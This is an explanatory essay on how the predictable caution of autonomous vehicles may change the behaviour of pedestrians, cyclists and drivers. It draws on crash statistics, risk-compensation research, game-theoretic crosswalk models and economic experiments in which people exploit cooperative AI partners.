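# How the predictable caution of autonomous vehicles changes the behaviour of pedestrians, cyclists and drivers

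## How road users anticipate one another, and what a car that gives way changes

An autonomous vehicle (AV) does all the driving itself, without human supervision. Driver-assistance systems, such as cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, are not AVs because a person must still watch the road. AVs already carry the public in several American and Chinese cities. In *Written Testimony* to the US Senate, Mauricio Peña (2026), chief safety officer of the driverless-taxi company Waymo, reported that the company's vehicles had driven nearly 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel and were providing more than 400,000 rides a week.

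Autonomous vehicles (AVs) share the street with pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, human drivers and other AVs. Engineers generally program an AV to allow for the mistakes of all these road users. It keeps long gaps, brakes hard when someone errs, and yields, meaning that it slows or stops to let another road user go first, whether or not the law requires it. People who meet such a car often enough learn what it will do. They may then step out sooner, cut in closer or watch less carefully, or they may behave much as before.

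### How people settle who goes first

Signals, signs and marked crossings give one party the right of way, but people do not always follow these rules. A driver with priority may wave a pedestrian across, and a pedestrian with priority may wait because the approaching car does not seem to be slowing. People mostly go by movement, since a car that slows early will probably stop and one that holds its speed probably will not. At low speeds, a glance, a hand gesture or a flash of the headlights can resolve any remaining doubt, but an AV has no driver for a pedestrian to make eye contact with.

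Pedestrians also have to judge whether they have time to cross. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres a second, so from 50 metres away it arrives in 3.6 seconds. An adult walking at an ordinary pace crosses a single lane in about 2.5 seconds, which leaves about a second to spare. From 30 metres away the same car arrives in 2.2 seconds, so a pedestrian who steps out then is relying on the driver to brake. Traffic researchers call the distance or time at which a person chooses to go the accepted gap. A related measure, time to collision, is the number of seconds until two road users would meet if neither changed speed or direction.

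Fear of being hit keeps most people from stepping out in the hope that a driver will stop. A pedestrian at the kerb cannot tell whether the driver is sober, attentive or willing to stop, and would suffer most from a wrong guess. Theorists model the standoff as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both want to avoid a crash. A car that reliably gives way removes much of the pedestrian's uncertainty.

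### What an AV does about the people around it

Both machines and people drive by sensing, predicting, planning and executing. In an autonomous vehicle, cameras, radar and laser scanners detect the objects around the car, and software classifies them. The software then predicts where each object could go over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths, some more likely than others. The planning software chooses a speed and course that leave a margin in case someone takes an unlikely path, so the car may slow beside a row of parked vans even if nobody has appeared between them.

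When its safety margin is too small, the car makes an emergency manoeuvre, such as braking hard, swerving or stopping dead. If a fault, a crash or a scene the software cannot interpret prevents it from continuing its trip, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, the engineering term for a stopped or otherwise stable state, ideally at the side of the road.

A failure at any of these steps can be fatal. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle, with a human operator on board, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software at first struggled to identify her, did not predict that she would cross in front of the car, and did not carry out the right evasive manoeuvre.

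Bystanders see an AV slow early, leave room and sometimes stop for no obvious reason. They see the same behaviour from every car in the fleet because all the cars run the same software. One patient AV is therefore good evidence of how the rest will behave, whereas human drivers vary so much that a pedestrian learns little about the next driver from meeting a patient one.

### The claim that people cause nine crashes in ten

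The usual argument for designing around human error is that it causes more than 90 percent of crashes. Taeihagh and Lim (2018), like many others, give the estimate as "at least 90%" in *Governing autonomous vehicles*, a survey of the technology's risks. The most quoted figure, 94 percent, comes from a short note by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

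NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) is based on 5,470 crashes that investigators examined at the scene between 2005 and 2007, weighted to represent about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. For each crash, the investigators normally named one "critical reason", the last event in the chain leading up to it. They assigned it to a driver in 94 percent of cases, to a vehicle in 2 percent and to the road or the weather in another 2 percent. The drivers' share included inattention and distraction, as well as decision errors such as misjudging a gap or making a false assumption about what someone else would do. Santokh Singh, who prepared the note, wrote that the critical reason was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" and did not assign fault.

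A study that assigns each crash a single critical reason would count a misread gap at a badly lit junction as the driver's error and leave out the lighting. The *Tri-level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents*, an older investigation in Monroe County, Indiana, allowed several causes per accident. Its in-depth team cited human factors as a probable cause in 92.6 percent of cases, the environment in 33.8 percent and the vehicle in 12.6 percent. Those shares add up to 139 percent, so human factors very often occurred alongside another cause.

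State agencies and the US Department of Transportation dropped the finding's caveat and said that 94 percent of serious crashes happen "due to human error", often while promoting AVs, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. Vice reported that NHTSA's website presented this as the "critical and tragic fact" behind the promise of automated vehicles. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, objected that the number relieved everyone else, including road builders and regulators, of responsibility. NHTSA took the figure down within days, according to Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022).

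The argument from human error has outlasted the original statistic. Britain's Department for Transport said in June 2025 that human error contributes to 88 percent of collisions, and the government repeated the figure a year later in a release carried by Wired-GOV, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). "Contributes to" is easier to defend than "due to", but the figure still does not show how many crashes self-driving vehicles would prevent.

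Estimates of the share of crashes that AVs could prevent are lower. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) attributes about half of crashes to overt error, such as impaired driving or breaking traffic rules. *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, draws on more than 5,000 files from the same survey that produced the 94 percent figure. It attributes 23 percent of crashes to failures of perception alone and 10 percent to drivers who were drunk, ill or asleep. A machine that only saw better than a person and was never drunk, ill or asleep would prevent that third, if every vehicle on the road drove itself and no sensor failed. To prevent the rest, AVs would have to put safety ahead of speed and convenience, for instance by driving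 more slowly than a person would where many people are walking.

Waymo's reported reduction in crashes is much larger than a third. Peña reported that its cars had a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers over the same mileage on comparable roads, and a twelfth as many involving a pedestrian. If the IIHS analysis is right, much of that reduction must come from caution rather than better perception. Making the cars less deferential, so that nobody can take advantage of them, might then lose some of that reduction.

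Designing for other people's mistakes doesn't depend on the 94 percent figure either. Homendy's preferred alternative, the Safe System approach, holds that people will inevitably make mistakes and that those mistakes should never kill anyone. The NTSB's *Intelligent Transportation Society (ITS) of America World Congress* (2022), a speech to a transport-technology conference, extends this principle to protecting people who make "an unsafe decision". Critics and users of the statistic therefore agree that the car should allow for other people's mistakes. Neither side's figures show whether people will make more unsafe decisions once they know that the car will protect them.

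### What people have done with added safety before

Behavioural adaptation is any change in how people act that follows a change in the vehicles or roads around them. *Long-term behavioural adaptation and learning curve of humans interacting with AVs* (Mbelekani and Yang, 2023) quotes a narrower definition from 1990, which covers only the changes that designers did not intend. Safety engineers worry most about risk compensation, in which people take more risk because they feel better protected.

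The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous. In 1975 he examined the safety features that the US government had made compulsory in cars in the 1960s, which Econlib lists as seat belts, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windshield, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without such devices. Peltzman argued that drivers who are less likely to die in a crash rationally drive with less care. After comparing deaths over time with economic and other trends, he concluded that this offset virtually all of the expected reduction in deaths. The devices saved some car occupants, but more pedestrians were killed and there were more non-fatal accidents.

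Peltzman's result did not hold up well. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, compared it with several studies that had found substantial reductions in occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering effects appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset.

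A stronger theory came from the psychologist Gerald Wilde, who proposed in 1982 that drivers have a preferred level of risk and adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches it. He called this risk homeostasis, by analogy with how the body keeps its temperature steady. It implies that a safety device cannot reduce accidents in the long run unless it changes the preferred level of risk. Wilde's evidence included countries that switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, a debate by Wilde, Robertson and Pless, includes the argument in favour of the theory that drivers were more careful after the switch, and that accidents fell until people noticed that the danger was smaller than they had feared.

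Researchers in Munich tested the theory directly with anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking under hard braking so the driver can still steer. One forecast was that fitting them to every German car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent. The researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with and without the brakes and recorded accidents from 1981 to 1983. Random assignment mattered because riskier drivers may be more likely to buy the brakes. Some types of crash became rarer and others more common, but the total did not change. The drivers with anti-lock brakes appeared to take less care on snow and ice than the brakes justified.

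Leonard Evans, a traffic-safety researcher, offered a way to compare such cases in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991). Let ΔS_eng be the fractional safety gain that engineers expect if nobody changes their behaviour, and ΔS_act the gain that actually follows. Then

ΔS_act = (1 + f) × ΔS_eng

where f measures the human response. If f is 0, the whole gain arrives. At −0.5 half of it is lost, at −1 all of it, and below −1 the measure does harm.

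Evans found cases all along this scale. For compulsory seat belts he put f between −0.1 and 0.2, meaning almost no offset and perhaps a little extra care. The Munich brakes fall between −1 and 0, because the number of crashes did not change but the crashes that the brakes seemed to provoke were milder than those they prevented. Evans and a colleague had also run an experiment in which drivers on a private road chose the last moment to pull across in front of an oncoming car. When the experimenters let the waiting car accelerate faster, which gave drivers an extra half-second of margin, they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter and so lost about three-quarters of the benefit. Painted pedestrian crossings are at the bottom of the scale. In a five-year comparison of 400 marked and 400 unmarked crosswalks, drivers hit about twice as many people at the marked ones, relative to the number crossing.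 Evans inferred that the paint made pedestrians feel safer although approaching drivers were no more careful, but the comparison did not measure how safe pedestrians felt.

Later work on anti-lock brakes is mixed. NHTSA lent drivers instrumented cars for a month with the brakes and a month without, and found no significant difference in speed, following distance or overtaking. A month may be too short to show a change. Mbelekani and Yang cite a scheme for driver-assistance systems in which trust develops over one to six months and behaviour is still shifting after a year. *The antilock braking system anomaly* recounts accident records in which General Motors cars with the brakes were in fewer fatal crashes that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles, while the risk of death for their own occupants rose, an effect that weakened in later data. If that was compensation, the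 added risk fell on the drivers themselves and people outside their cars benefited, the reverse of what Peltzman described.

No single percentage sums this up, and Evans thought most of the evidence too uncertain to yield one. In most of the cases he reviewed where a measure worked, people gave back only part of the safety gain. Their response depends partly on whether they notice the change. Steel beams hidden inside car doors produce almost no response, because hardly anyone knows they are there. A car that stops for everyone is very noticeable, and a pedestrian in a hurry can benefit from it immediately.

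The comparison is limited because most of these studies concern drivers reacting to their own cars, whereas the people who adapt to an AV are mostly outside it. The painted crosswalk is a closer comparison, but an AV, unlike a crosswalk, can brake, so some of the added confidence may be justified. Mbelekani and Yang describe pedestrians' adaptation to AVs over time as "largely unexplored". They expect pedestrians to learn quickly at first and then level off, as people do with other skills, though perhaps on a different timescale. They also cite a finding that roughly 35 percent of pedestrians walked into the road when a display on an AV was lit, even though the car was not slowing down.

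### Four ways conduct can change

In 2018, Taeihagh and Lim noted the worry that pedestrians might become less cautious around AVs because they feel safer. Such a change could have several causes.

*Exploitation* is deliberately taking priority from an AV because one expects it to give way, as when a driver forces a merge in front of a driverless taxi but would not try it with a human taxi driver. *Recalibration* is gradually accepting smaller safety margins around AVs because experience suggests that they are safe, with no intent to take advantage. *Carry-over* is applying expectations learned from AVs to human drivers, as when a cyclist who is used to AVs that always stop pulls out in front of a human driver who may not. *Surprise* occurs when an AV does something a human driver would not, such as stopping abruptly in a moving lane, and the people around it have no habitual response.

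Exploitation and recalibration can look identical on a traffic camera, since both appear as a shorter accepted gap, but they call for different remedies. Someone who exploits the car might respond to a horn, a fine or a car that yields less readily. Exploitation resembles moral hazard in insurance, where people take less care because someone else will bear part of the cost. Someone who has recalibrated may be right about how the car will behave. In either case the result is mostly delay and hard braking for the AV's passengers, unless the car fails to stop. With carry-over, the harm falls instead on the cyclist or pedestrian, perhaps on a street with no AV in sight.

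A car can surprise other drivers before they have learned how it behaves, and crash data on anti-lock brakes give some idea of how dangerous this can be. On wet roads in five American states, cars with these brakes were 32 percent less likely than cars without them to run into the vehicle ahead, but 30 percent more likely to be struck from behind.

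## A game of chicken at the crosswalk: Adam Millard-Ball's prediction

Adam Millard-Ball, then a professor of environmental studies at the University of California, Santa Cruz, used the game of chicken to predict how pedestrians would treat self-driving cars. His paper, *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, appeared online in October 2016 and in print in 2018. It predicts that pedestrians will exploit the cars' caution on a scale that could change how cities work.

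Millard-Ball (2016) summarised the reasoning for city planners in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*. In the original game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. At a crosswalk, the players are a pedestrian and the driver of an approaching car, and each can go or give way.

| | Driver goes | Driver gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian goes** | Collision, far worse for the pedestrian | Pedestrian saves time, driver loses a few seconds |
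| **Pedestrian waits** | Driver saves time, pedestrian loses a few seconds | Both lose time and must try again |

The game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. Either the pedestrian goes and the driver gives way, or the driver goes and the pedestrian waits. Local custom helps determine which one occurs. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a street in Rome where residents cross calmly through the traffic while tourists hesitate and then dash. Where drivers expect pedestrians to wait, stepping out is more dangerous, which gives pedestrians more reason to wait and so sustains the custom.

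Millard-Ball wrote that pedestrians on most streets give way even when they have the right of way, because misjudging the driver could be so dangerous. In *Self-driving cars will pave way for people-friendly streets, says study* (Huseyin, 2016), he says that even an attentive driver may not believe the pedestrian will step out.

An AV does not drink or look at a phone, and it follows the law. Its maker also has a strong reason to keep it cautious, because a company whose car hit a pedestrian would face enormous legal problems, as Millard-Ball explained in the Maclean's article *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*. A player can win at chicken by convincing the other player that they would rather die than swerve. An AV cannot do this, so a pedestrian who steps off the kerb in front of one can expect to go first every time.

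### How certain a pedestrian has to be

A short calculation shows why the step from "usually stops" to "always stops" matters so much. Let b be what a pedestrian gains by crossing first, L the loss from being hit, and q the chance that the car yields. Waiting counts as zero. Crossing is worth it on average when

q × b − (1 − q) × L > 0, which means q > L / (b + L).

With b = 1 and L = 999, the pedestrian should cross only if the chance that the car yields exceeds 99.9 percent. The pedestrian should therefore wait if the driver fails to yield once in 100 encounters or once in 500, but cross if the driver fails only once in 2,000. If the car always yields, q is 1 and L no longer affects the choice, so the pedestrian should cross however bad a collision would be.

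In a real crowd the change would be more gradual, because people differ. Someone about to miss a train might put b at 10 rather than 1, which lowers the threshold to about 99 percent. The formula also assumes that people know the odds and weigh them carefully, but nobody at a kerb knows the odds.

### Why no car can always yield

Millard-Ball made the prediction conditional on sight lines and speeds that leave the car enough room to brake. A car travelling at 13.4 metres a second (30 miles an hour) might begin to brake 0.3 seconds after a pedestrian steps out and then slow at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. It would travel 13.4 × 0.3 = 4.0 metres before the brakes act and 13.4² / (2 × 7) = 12.8 metres while braking, about 17 metres in all. Pedestrians could therefore count on it to yield only if they stepped out farther ahead than that.

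Someone who steps out 12 metres ahead of this car will be hit at about 30 kilometres an hour. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) cites World Health Organization figures that put the risk of death at about 10 percent at that speed and 50 percent at 45 kilometres an hour. So a car that cannot stop in time can still make the collision much less deadly by braking.

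The same arithmetic shows where exploitation is physically possible. A pedestrian needs about 2.5 seconds to cross a lane, and in that time the car covers about 33 metres. Anyone who steps out with more room than that gets across without help. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, the slow case that Michieli and Badia use, also needs about 33 metres to stop, so stepping out any closer to such a driver risks a crash. The quicker AV opens up a strip between about 17 and 33 metres where a pedestrian can force it to brake and still be safe. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, call such a strip the trust zone, because there the pedestrian cannot get clear alone and relies on the car to slow. (They measure it by the width of the car rather than of the lane.)

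Michieli and Badia assume that an AV brakes at 2.5 m/s². At that rate the car would need about 40 metres to stop, so a pedestrian who steps out inside the trust zone forces it to brake harder, which is uncomfortable for the passengers. Rain lengthens the stopping distance, and a parked van can hide the pedestrian until the car is too close to stop.

### Recognition, trust and the other cars

Millard-Ball conceded, as Huseyin reported, that his prediction also requires either that people can recognise AVs or that very few human drivers remain. If nobody can tell the cars apart, AVs always yield and human drivers yield 99 percent of the time, the average chance of yielding reaches the 99.9 percent threshold only when AVs make up 90 percent of traffic. If human drivers yield 90 percent of the time, AVs must make up 99 percent. Until then, the risk that a car has a human driver who won't yield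 deters pedestrians from exploiting AVs.

According to Discover's *Volvo Fears Human Drivers Will Bully Driverless Cars*, Volvo planned to test 100 self-driving cars on London's main roads in 2018 and to leave them unmarked, so that they looked like any other Volvo. The company was more worried about drivers than pedestrians. A Volvo executive expected people to brake harshly in front of a marked car to challenge it. IBTimes UK's *Autonomous Volvos will look like normal cars to prevent bullying* linked the plan to a London School of Economics survey of 12,000 drivers, one of whom promised to be "overtaking all the time because they'll be sticking to the rules". The article also noted that cameras and laser scanners on the roof would show that the car was self-driving.

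Even if disguising AVs as ordinary cars works, drivers behind them get no warning that they may stop where a person would not. Millard-Ball noted that in almost all the early collisions involving Google's self-driving cars, another driver had rear-ended the car, surprised that it had stopped for a pedestrian. The disguise also becomes less useful as AVs spread, since pedestrians can eventually assume that any car is one.

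Michieli and Badia assume the opposite, that people can tell AVs from human-driven vehicles. In their model, a cyclist at a pedestrian crossing may ride across, get off and walk, or wait, and the approaching vehicle may go or stop. They gave the cyclist 20 points for riding across in front of a car that stops and −500 for a collision while riding. The cyclist then always rides across in front of an AV but only about 6 percent of the time in front of a human driver. In their simulations, collisions fall as the share of AVs rises, even though cyclists become bolder. This result depends heavily on the assumption that AVs always stop. The payoffs are illustrative rather than measured, although the trend held when Michieli and Badia varied them.

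Pedestrians need a lot of experience with AVs to justify full trust. Someone who has watched AVs stop 100 times without a failure has good evidence that they fail less than about 3 percent of the time. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, it takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. That many encounters would take a long time to accumulate, so a pedestrian who crosses with complete confidence is relying on the fleet's reputation or a hunch. Yvkoff (2016), in *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, doubted that many people would take such a "leap of faith" with a 3,000-pound machine. People may trust a car long before the evidence justifies it, but they then bear the risk.

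On a two-lane street, a pedestrian who steps in front of an AV may still have to pass a human driver in the next lane. If the AV is certain to stop, the chance of crossing safely is the chance that the human driver stops, which may be lower than usual because the halted AV can block that driver's view. In mixed traffic, a rational pedestrian therefore exploits AVs mainly on one-lane streets or when the other lane is clear.

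### Three futures for the city

Millard-Ball described three ways things might go if the conditions hold and most cars in a city centre drive themselves. He expected that none would wholly prevail.

In the scenario Millard-Ball calls pedestrian supremacy, people cross wherever they like, children play in residential streets and cyclists ride in the middle of the lane. AVs drive slowly through the city centre or drop their passengers at its edge, and people walk or cycle for many trips because it is quicker. Planners could encourage this with shared streets such as the Dutch *woonerf*, where cars and pedestrians use the same space. Passengers would have a slow ride, which Millard-Ball compares to "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children" in a university press release, *Pedestrians walk freely in a world of self-driving cars* (2016).

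A city that values traffic speed could respond with rules and barriers instead. It could remove crosswalks, put up fences between pavement and road, and fine jaywalkers more often. It could also excuse AV makers from liability when a pedestrian was at fault. Pedestrians would then have less freedom of movement, including those who never took advantage of an AV's caution. Maclean's describes a similar choice in the 1920s, when motor cars were killing thousands of children who were used to playing in the streets of North American cities. Cincinnati's voters rejected a proposal to limit cars mechanically to 40 kilometres an hour, and cities built playgrounds and taught people to look both ways.

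Michieli and Badia tested a fine in their model. It cut the cyclist's reward for riding across in front of a stopping AV from 20 points to 5, and the cyclist then waited while the AV drove on. But they also raised the reward for waiting beside a stopped AV from 3 points to 15, reasoning that waiting would now be the correct behaviour. Without that increase, the cyclist would still have ridden across. The model also assumed that the cyclist would always be fined, whereas jaywalking fines are rarely certain.

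The remaining possibility is that people keep driving themselves. A human driver retains what Millard-Ball calls "the credible threat" of hitting a jaywalker, and so gets through town faster. Some travellers may prefer that speed to being able to read or work on the way, and AVs would then spread slowly. Millard-Ball also suggested that one AV could cut in front of another because the second is sure to brake, which would make congestion worse.

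### Sequential chicken

Each player in Millard-Ball's game makes one choice, but a real car and pedestrian watch each other for several seconds as they approach. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) models this as a game with many moves, called sequential chicken. It divides the two paths into squares and time into turns. On each turn, both players choose at the same moment whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). Slowing delays a player, but reaching the crossing point together is far worse. As soon as one slows and the other does not, the faster one goes first.

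The solution works backwards from the crossing point. In a simplified version with round numbers, suppose that the two players are level, that slowing loses a player one second, and that a collision is as bad for each as losing 100 seconds. On the last turn they collide if they choose the same speed. If both play the same strategy, the stable one is to slow with a probability of 99/199, just under half. Each then expects to lose about 50 seconds. On the turn before, choosing the same speed therefore means an expected loss of about 50 seconds rather than 100, so each is slightly less likely to slow. This expected loss roughly halves with every turn further back, until it is small. Seven turns before the last, each slows only about 22 percent of the time. Two players who start level at that turn still collide in about 0.6 percent of approaches.

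Fox and colleagues concluded that when position is the only signal, the best strategy for both players must include some chance of a collision. A car that always yields removes that chance, so the pedestrian has no reason to slow. If every pedestrian on a busy street reasons this way, the car never moves, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Camara and Fox, who work on robotics and transport in Britain, argue that a car cannot make progress unless it can impose some penalty on people who block it. The argument is strongest where pedestrians arrive in an unbroken stream. On a quiet street, an AV that yields to everyone loses only a few seconds each time.

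*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first test of the game with a real self-driving vehicle. Each of 27 volunteers crossed 20 times in front of a small one-person car programmed to play sequential chicken. For safety, the car moved at 0.2 metres a second, and the volunteers had to place a foot on every floor tile, which slowed them by a similar ratio. A person in the car could cut the motor at any time. As the distance closed, the volunteers became more likely to yield, much as the model predicts. Within the last metre, however, nearly everyone yielded, whereas the model predicts that about half would.

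In the best fit, pedestrians treated a collision as only as bad as losing 3 seconds, although people would surely give up far more time to avoid being hit by a car. Earlier tests in virtual reality implied that they treated a collision as almost infinitely bad. Soni and Fox suggest that volunteers may have trusted the person in the car to stop it. Three volunteers said they had pushed ahead on purpose to test that person and would have been less aggressive without the safeguard. This is a small piece of direct evidence for Millard-Ball's mechanism. The experiment did not include a car that always yields, so it cannot show whether such a car would freeze.

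### Discomfort instead of danger

Camara and Fox call it unethical to program a car to hit someone occasionally, and add that the law might treat a resulting death as premeditated. In the game, a milder penalty also works if the car imposes it more often, so they propose that a car could make an assertive pedestrian uncomfortable by coming close. The anthropologist Edward Hall had described the distances at which people feel crowded, with an intimate zone of up to 0.45 metres, a personal zone from there to 1.2 metres, and wider social and public zones. Other penalties under discussion include a horn and a jet of water.

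Under the threshold formula, a milder penalty has to be imposed more often to deter pedestrians. If the loss L is 3 rather than 999, and b is still 1, the pedestrian crosses whenever the chance of yielding exceeds 75 percent. To deter people, the car would have to crowd more than a quarter of those who step out, whereas a real danger would deter them at a chance of one in 1,000. Many of the people it crowded would have done nothing worse than cross a road.

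Speed is a more severe limit on the idea. With the same 0.3-second delay and hard braking as before, a car can stop within 1.2 metres only if it is travelling below about 9 kilometres an hour. Above that speed, a car that enters someone's personal zone endangers them. The method therefore suits a delivery robot on a pavement or a car edging through a crowd, but does little for an AV at ordinary street speed. Its legal status is also unsettled. Camara and Fox report that the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, considered their model when it studied automated vehicles. They find almost no precedent for engineers deliberately imposing even slight harm on the public so that others can travel faster.

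### Two kinds of AV

Waymo has since taken the simpler course of making its cars drive more assertively. In 2026 Yoo and Slavkovik, in *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction*, proposed restoring uncertainty by mixing two kinds of AV. They begin with a "default" AV that stops for everyone, even jaywalkers. Since it never hits anybody, the pedestrian's best choice is always to go, and they call this a "no chicken" game. They then replace this car with two types, one that puts people outside the car first and one that puts its passengers first. The passenger-first car prefers a minor collision to stopping, so it always goes.

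The pedestrian knows that both types of car exist but cannot tell which is approaching, so must go by the odds. The car chooses its best reply to what the pedestrian will do. Yoo and Slavkovik find that crossing can be the pedestrian's best choice only if the share of outsider-first cars is at least (e − a)/(c − a), where a is the pedestrian's payoff from a collision, c the payoff when the car yields and e the payoff from waiting. If the payoff from waiting is zero, this is L/(b + L), the same threshold as before. With b = 1 and L = 999, one passenger-first car in 500 would be enough to keep pedestrians at the kerb.

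Above the threshold, the model has two equilibria. Either pedestrians still wait for every car, or they cross and only the outsider-first cars stop. Yoo and Slavkovik advise policymakers to keep the outsider-first share "close to, but below 1". This is tolerable only if nearly everyone is deterred from crossing. If the share were 99.95 percent and people did cross, one crossing in 2,000 would meet a car that kept going, which would mean 50 collisions a day in a city with 100,000 such crossings.

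Yoo and Slavkovik also want makers to advertise their cars' ethical principles. The threat works only if pedestrians know that passenger-first cars exist. But if a maker sold only one type, pedestrians could identify it by the badge and again step out safely in front of the outsider-first cars. The proposal covers only pedestrians who cross illegally. At marked crosswalks and traffic lights, Yoo and Slavkovik expect even passenger-first cars to yield, so pedestrians there could still count on every AV to stop.

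## Experiments: do people take advantage of a cooperative machine?

Theorists chose the payoffs in the crosswalk models, such as the points a player gains for crossing first or loses in a collision. Experimenters can instead pay people to play such games with a machine and record what they do. Other researchers have put pedestrians in front of simulated AVs, watched them around real ones, or asked them whether they would cross. The results are mixed, partly because few of the experiments measured the same thing.

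### Games for money

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments with nearly 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labour market. People played with either an anonymous person or an AI agent, and knew which. They met their partner only once, so they didn't have to worry about revenge or reputation.

In the Trust game, which 403 people played, the first player can either end the game, which gives each player 30 points (worth 60 cents), or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player. Letting the second player decide makes sense only if the first player expects the second to share.

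Karpus and colleagues tested whether people might cooperate less with a machine because they distrust it and protect themselves, or because they trust it and take advantage of it. Distrust should make first players less willing to cooperate with an AI, but 78 percent of them trusted an AI and 74 percent trusted a human. When the partner had already trusted them, 75 percent of second players shared with a human and only 34 percent with an AI. They had not expected less of the AI, since 79 percent had predicted that a human partner would cooperate and 83 percent that an AI would.

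The other games gave smaller differences. The table shows the share of people who cooperated.

| Game | People making the choice | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 150 | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 201 | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 204 | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 205 | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, last move | 100 | 43% | 22% |

Karpus and colleagues included the Stag Hunt to test whether people like to beat machines. In that game, a player who lets down a cooperative partner finishes ahead of the partner but earns 50 points instead of 100. The small difference between human and AI partners was not statistically significant, so players seem to have exploited the AI for the money.

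In the Reciprocity game, the partner does the player a favour that cannot earn the partner anything extra. The player then either splits two dollars evenly or keeps it all. People who kept it all reported less guilt when the partner was an AI.

Chicken is the closest of these games to the crosswalk. If both players give way, each gets 70 points. If only one pushes ahead, that player gets 100 and the other 20. If both push ahead, neither gets any. Compared with giving way, pushing ahead gains 30 points if the partner gives way and loses 20 otherwise. By the crosswalk formula, L / (b + L), pushing ahead gives the higher average score whenever the partner gives way more than 40 percent of the time. The AI gave way about 69 percent of the time, because the experimenters had it copy the human players. At that rate, pushing ahead averaged about 69 points and giving way about 55, yet most people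 gave way even to the AI.

A "crash" in this game costs 40 cents more than giving way. At a real kerb, a person might need to be 99.9 percent sure that the car will yield before stepping out, so someone who would push ahead for a dollar in the game may well wait.

This result differs from Millard-Ball's prediction, in which pedestrians step out because the car is certain to stop. The AI in these games was no more generous or reliable than a person, but Karpus's players still took more from it, apparently because doing so bothered them less. An AV is both more reliable than a human driver and not a person, so the two motives could combine.

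Karpus and colleagues repeated two of the games with a different description of the AI. In the Trust game, with 422 people, second players exploited the AI again. In Chicken, with 214 people, more players gave way than before. They attribute this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic. Chicken is the game that most resembles traffic, but its result is the least secure.

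### Why a machine might get less in return

Karpus and colleagues suggest that people cooperate because they recognise that each side is giving something up. A machine that shares is only following its program, not resisting temptation as a person would, so people may feel they owe it nothing. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, de Melo and Terada (2019) instead propose that people sort humans into "us" and machines into "them", and cooperate less with machines. Karpus and colleagues object that people usually cooperate less with outsiders because they expect less cooperation from them, whereas players in their experiments expected as much from the AI as from a human.

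If people cooperate less because they know they are facing a machine, disguising the machine should help. In earlier experiments that Karpus and colleagues review, algorithms could draw people into cooperation over repeated games, but only while people believed they were playing with a person. This gives some support to Volvo's plan to leave its test cars unmarked. But Karpus and colleagues warn that people who cannot tell machines from humans may start to treat humans as badly as they treat machines, which on the road would be a form of carry-over.

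*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) presents less than perfectly fair machines as a way to win back the cooperation that machines lose. Karpus and colleagues worry that people may exploit AI more readily if industry and lawmakers tell the public that it will always be benevolent.

### Guilt in Japan and the United States

People in Japan treated the machine better than Americans did. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) gave Japanese versions of the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma to 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who had played the same games for the earlier paper. Among second players in the Trust game, 56 percent of the Japanese shared with an AI, against 34 percent of the Americans. In the Prisoner's Dilemma,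 the Japanese cooperated about equally often with humans (41 percent) and AIs (42 percent).

After each game, the players rated their feelings from 0 to 6. Japanese players who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average. Americans rated theirs at 0.7 after exploiting an AI and 1.5 after exploiting a human. *Cultural differences in exploitation of artificial agents*, a press release from LMU, the Munich university where Karpus works, attributes the difference in behaviour between the countries to guilt. But the link is only a correlation. The players rated their feelings after they had chosen and seen the outcome, so the ratings cannot show that guilt had held anyone back.

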